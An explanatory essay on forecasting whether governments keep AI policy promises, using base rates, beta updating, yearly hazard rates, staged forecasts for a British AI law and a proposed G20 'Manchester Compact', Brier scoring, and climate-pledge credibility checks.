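### Letting a few AI cases move the base rate

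None of these base rates come from promises about AI, and there are too few AI promises to replace them. A beta distribution lets a forecaster combine the two. It describes uncertainty about a rate with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which work like imaginary past successes and failures. Its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*). After *n* new cases with *k* successes, the average becomes

(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

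A forecaster who starts from the British rate of 86 percent and gives it the weight of ten cases would set *a* to 8.6 and *b* to 1.4. Governments have recently made four prominent attempts to pass laws on AI developers. The European Union and South Korea passed theirs, Canada's bill never became law, and Australia dropped the mandatory guardrails it had proposed in 2024. Adding these two successes and two failures lowers the average to 10.6 / 14, or 76 percent.

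These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends a good deal on counting the old rate as ten cases. Counting it as only five gives 70 percent, and counting it as 30 gives 82 percent. The weight should reflect how closely the forecaster thinks AI laws resemble ordinary pledges. The forecaster can also easily pick the AI cases unfairly, since the best-known successes and failures come to mind first. None of these four was a British manifesto pledge, so there is reason not to let them outweigh the older evidence.

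### Deadlines and the time left

A promise with no date might succeed in any year. If it has the same chance *h* in every year that it remains open, the chance that the government keeps it within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

The second term is the chance that the commitment stays open every year. If *h* is 25 percent, the chance that it closes is 44 percent over two years and 68 percent over four.

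In practice, *h* falls as a government ages. Duval and François Pétry recorded when governments kept each of 828 federal promises in Canada (1993–2015) and 603 in Quebec (1994–2014). They counted a promised law as kept on the day it received assent. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the share of promises still open at the start of each year that governments kept, at least in part, during that year.

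| Year of the term | Canada, kept | Share of open promises | Quebec, kept | Share of open promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 286 | 35 percent | 151 | 25 percent |
| Second | 165 | 30 percent | 124 | 27 percent |
| Third | 86 | 23 percent | 62 | 19 percent |
| Fourth or later | 28 | 10 percent | 25 | 9 percent |

Canadian governments kept 68 percent of their promises overall, which is what a constant rate of 25 percent a year would produce over four years. But applying that rate halfway through a term would give a promise that is still open a 44 percent chance of being kept, while the actual share was 30 percent in Canada (114 of 377) and 27 percent in Quebec (87 of 328). When the yearly rate varies, the forecaster should multiply the chances of a promise staying open in each remaining year and subtract the result from 1. For the last two Canadian years, this gives 1 − 0.772 × 0.904,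 or 30 percent.

The decline is partly due to governments that fell early, because their open promises stay in the count for years those governments never reached. Duval and Pétry found a similar decline when they left out minority governments, so early collapses cannot be the main cause. (Their model's own predicted probabilities, which start at 96 percent in Canada, are not yearly or quarterly chances for open promises. The number of observations implies that the model also includes the quarters after a government had kept a promise.)

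Duval and Pétry suggest that governments concentrate on their program early in the term, and later face new demands and changed circumstances. Governments probably also keep the easiest promises first, so the remaining ones are harder on average. The decline in promise-keeping over the term was slower when the budget was in surplus. One theory of elections predicts the opposite pattern, in which governments save popular measures for the last year because voters have short memories.

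### The British AI law at three dates

The question about binding duties in Britain shows how a forecast should change as evidence arrives. The three estimates use only information that was public at the time, but they are not a fair test of the method because anyone who reconstructs an old forecast knows what happened next.

A forecast made at the end of July 2024 would start from 86 percent, less about 3 points because that figure includes promises to leave policy unchanged. That gives 83 percent, or odds of 4.88. The King's Speech had mentioned legislation but listed no bill, and observers expected companies to lobby against legislation. I put the ratio for these signs at 0.5, which is a judgment. It lowers the odds to 2.44 and the probability to 71 percent. A ratio of 0.3 would give 59 percent, and 0.7 would give 77 percent. A sensible forecast for a law in force by the end of 2025 was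 no higher than 15 percent, since the government had not scheduled a bill.

By early July 2026, two years had passed without a law. Of the promises that governments eventually kept, only 20 percent in Canada and 24 percent in Quebec were fulfilled after the second year, so two years without a law would multiply the odds by 0.20 to 0.24. A factor of 0.3 is more suitable for Britain because its parliaments can last five years and the earlier forecast already allowed for a slow start. Ministers also feared the American reaction and had tied the bill to a dispute over copyright, while Canada and Australia had failed to pass similar laws. Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham, who was about to become prime minister. A further factor of 0.6 for this bad news, again a judgment, lowers the odds to 2.44 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.44, and the probability to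 about 30 percent.

**Early December 2026.** By now there were two ways to reach a binding duty, so it is clearer to estimate each one.

- *The cyber bill.* The government had promised to pass it and had tabled a clause on AI companies. If Parliament has a 90 percent chance of passing the clause, and there is then a 45 percent chance that it leads to a real duty on a frontier developer before the election, this route has about a 40 percent chance.
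- *A dedicated AI law.* Burnham wanted international principles first, and Business Quarter reports that the government's reply of November 20 to Parliament's human rights committee emphasized the role of existing regulators. That leaves about 1.7 years between the G20 summit of November 2027 and the last possible election date. At 10 percent a year, the rate for the end of a term in Canada, the chance is 1 − 0.9^1.7, or 16 percent.

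If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.84, or about 50 percent. But the same ministers control both, and a government that loses interest in one will probably lose interest in the other, so around 45 percent is more realistic. Most of that probability comes from partial fulfillment through a cybersecurity law. The chance of the fuller law that Labour seemed to promise is about one in six.

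The forecast fell by about 40 points in two years, then recovered by 15 in five months. A forecaster who kept the original 71 percent because the deadline was still far off would have ignored the fact that nothing had happened, which was the most useful information.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain has also made a promise on AI with an earlier deadline. In September 2026 Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with the aim of a single set of global principles and standards (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Politico had just reported that he was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The plan is now called the Manchester Compact. The leaders will meet on November 27 and 28, 2027 (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Manchester to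 host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*).

In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a release from the Prime Minister's Office, Britain promises only to put AI at the top of the agenda "with the aim of agreeing" the compact. It can keep that promise even if the talks fail. Whether other governments will agree to the compact is a separate and more interesting question.

#### Evidence for and against an agreement

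The main obstacle is the United States. Hours before Burnham's speech, Donald Trump told the same assembly that his country rejects any global scheme to control AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington was pressing G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. That request leaves room for a compact of shared principles, which would not need a new body, but Trump's wider objection may rule one out.

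China has its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai in July 2026 without the United States. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that G20 innovation ministers, including China's and Britain's representatives, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies on September 2, agreeing on points such as pro-innovation policy and workforce development. The G20 can therefore still agree on a technology statement, at least when it asks for little on safety.

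There are also reasons for hope. Canada has signaled that it wants to give more weight to public trust and safety. Burnham says some people in the AI companies want governments to intervene. He also told MPs, according to the transcript Byrne published, that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Further attacks would make it easier to persuade other leaders.

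Burnham is following the example of Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. The Greek news site Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) reports a Politico analysis that makes this comparison and points to disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable. Brown also had an advantage that Burnham lacks, because the financial crisis had already done its damage when the leaders met.

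#### A range for the forecast

The forecast depends heavily on what counts as success, so it is best to ask three questions about where things stand at the end of November 28, 2027.

| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Has any group of G20 members endorsed a text on AI safety that Britain presents as the compact? | 75 to 90 percent |
| Have the United States, China and at least 13 other members endorsed a text covering human control, incident reporting by developers and independent checks? | 15 to 40 percent |
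| Does the text create legally binding duties for developers? | Below 5 percent |

Six recent international texts that covered AI give a rough base rate for the middle question. The United States and China both endorsed three of them, from Bletchley, New Delhi and the G20 ministers' meeting in September 2026. China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, and the United States refused to sign in Paris. The United States also stayed outside the 2025 G20 declaration in Johannesburg, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The base rate is therefore three in six, which is a probability of 50%, or odds of 1.

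The compact would require more than most of those texts, and Trump has already objected to the idea. Adjusting for both with a ratio of 0.4, which is a judgment, lowers the probability to 29 percent. Breaking the question into parts gives a similar answer. If the United States has a 50 percent chance of endorsing some text on AI safety, China has an 80 percent chance of joining it, and the text has a 60 percent chance of keeping all three elements, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24 percent. A forecaster who needs a single number could use 27 percent. The wide range better reflects the uncertainty, because six texts are a small sample and the other inputs are guesses.

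The following events should move that number.

| Event | New forecast |
|---|---|
| The Miami summit in December 2026 agrees on a passage about AI safety | About 40 percent |
| The Miami text warns governments against overseeing AI | About 15 percent |
| The United States and China name contact points for their channel on AI incidents | Up by about 5 points |
| Trump publicly supports international checks on developers | Above 50 percent |
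| Negotiators drop incident reporting or independent checks from a draft | Below 10 percent |
| Britain announces that it will go ahead without the United States | Below 5 percent, though the first question becomes almost certain |

American policy could change in either direction. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported divisions within the administration over AI, so the official position in late 2026 may not last until the summit. The British position may not last either. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) notes that Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically, given how much changed in his first four months. Burnham accepts that governments may need to introduce some safeguards before the leaders meet.

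The AI Security Institute is supposed to fulfil a smaller promise first, by publishing details of new international standards before the Miami meeting. Britain has a body to do the work and needs nobody else's consent, so 85 to 90 percent is a reasonable forecast that it will be done on time. If the institute misses the date, that would be an early sign that the larger timetable is slipping.

### Recording and scoring forecasts

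A record should contain the question, the date, the probability and the reasons for it. When new evidence arrives, the forecaster should add an entry and leave the old one in place. Otherwise, the forecaster can easily misremember having been less sure of a forecast that turned out wrong.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

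(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every number, so it is worth checking which version a source uses.)

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a British AI law would come in 2025. No such law came that year, so someone who believed him and gave it a 90 percent chance would have scored 0.81, while a forecast of 15 percent would have scored 0.02. Squaring the error makes confident mistakes count heavily, so forecasters get their best score on average by stating the probability they believe.

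A single score is weak evidence of skill. If a forecaster gives each of many promises a 70 percent chance and governments keep exactly 70 percent of them, the average score is 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. Luck affects individual scores so much that it would take more than 80 independent questions to clearly distinguish that difference from chance, and the four AI summits together produced only about ten checkable promises.

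Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by scoring their predictions about the smaller steps toward keeping a promise. For Britain, they could ask whether the institute publishes its standards before Miami, whether the National Cyber Action Plan appears on December 9 as promised, and whether the cyber bill becomes law by the end of June 2027. These questions give feedback within months, although a forecaster who predicts publication dates well may be worse at predicting whether a government will confront a powerful industry.

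### How well forecasters do on AI policy

Nobody seems to have published a systematic record of how well forecasting platforms, prediction markets or AI forecasters have done on AI policy questions. The results from 2025 and 2026 cover general questions, mostly about politics, economics and current events.

AI systems have improved quickly on those. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) still led the best language model on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 to the model's 0.101. By November 2026, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters equaled or beat the best humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. The leading systems come from specialized companies, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six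 months behind them.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster of this kind is usually an ordinary frontier model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. It also repeats a startup founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A story like this is much weaker evidence than a tournament. Founders who lost money have less reason to tell anyone, and a profit across many markets does not show how well the system understands AI laws.

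AI forecasters' success on general questions is a good reason to consult them about AI promises, but Alexander argues that researchers still need to learn how performance declines on less traditional questions. One example is the conditional forecast, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. AI policy needs many forecasts of this type. A British minister might want to know how likely companies are to delay their models if Parliament requires testing, but if Parliament doesn't require it, no one will learn the answer.

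Prediction markets and platforms have other limits. They mostly offer questions that interest a wide audience, and Alexander complains about how they handle resolution rules. Many government promises are also vague, and questions about them take years to resolve, so traders must lock up money for a long time and may then lose it in a dispute over wording.

A forecaster can give an AI model the same question and resolution rule, record its answer beside their own, and score both. Old promises are a poor test because the model may have learned their outcomes during training. If the two answers for a new promise differ widely, the best use of the disagreement is to compare the reasons behind them, since either forecaster may have found a bill or a budget that the other missed.

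### Credibility ratings for climate pledges

Climate researchers have tried a different approach to a similar problem. Instead of calculating a probability, they rate how credible each government's pledge is.

For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022), David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg asked more than 800 experts on climate policy and science to judge national pledges under the Paris Agreement. The experts tended to consider the more ambitious pledges more credible, and the quality of a country's political institutions explained much of the difference in rated credibility between countries. That goes against the idea that governments mainly keep promises that require little. But experts who admire a country may rate it highly on everything, and the ratings measure what experts expect rather than what governments later did.

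*Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (Rogelj et al., 2023) relied less on opinion. It checked whether the net-zero targets of 35 countries were legally binding, whether they had a credible plan behind them, and whether current policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade. About 90 percent of the targets inspired low confidence. Forecasters can adapt the same three checks to promises about AI.

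| Promise | Legal force | Plan | Action under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI from December 2027 | Yes | Detailed law, but standards still missing | Some states have named their authorities |
| Australian AI safety regulator | Not yet | Announcement and a review with 18 recommendations | No law yet |
| British law on the most powerful models | No | No timetable for a dedicated law | Clause in the cyber bill |
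| Manchester Compact | No | Four principles and a summit date | Institute preparing standards |

These checks are quick, and two people will probably agree on most of the answers. They also reveal weaknesses that a general base rate hides, such as the missing timetable in Britain. But a rating of "low confidence" could mean a 10 or a 40 percent chance, so it can't be scored the way a probability can. Researchers also can't yet compare most of the climate ratings with results, because the net-zero dates are decades away.

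AI promises usually come due sooner, so they are better for testing the method. A forecaster could rate several dozen promises now, wait two or three years, and calculate the share that governments kept in each category. Those shares could serve as base rates. Until then, the ratings are more useful for deciding which promises deserve a closer look than for choosing between a probability of 30 percent and one of 50 percent.
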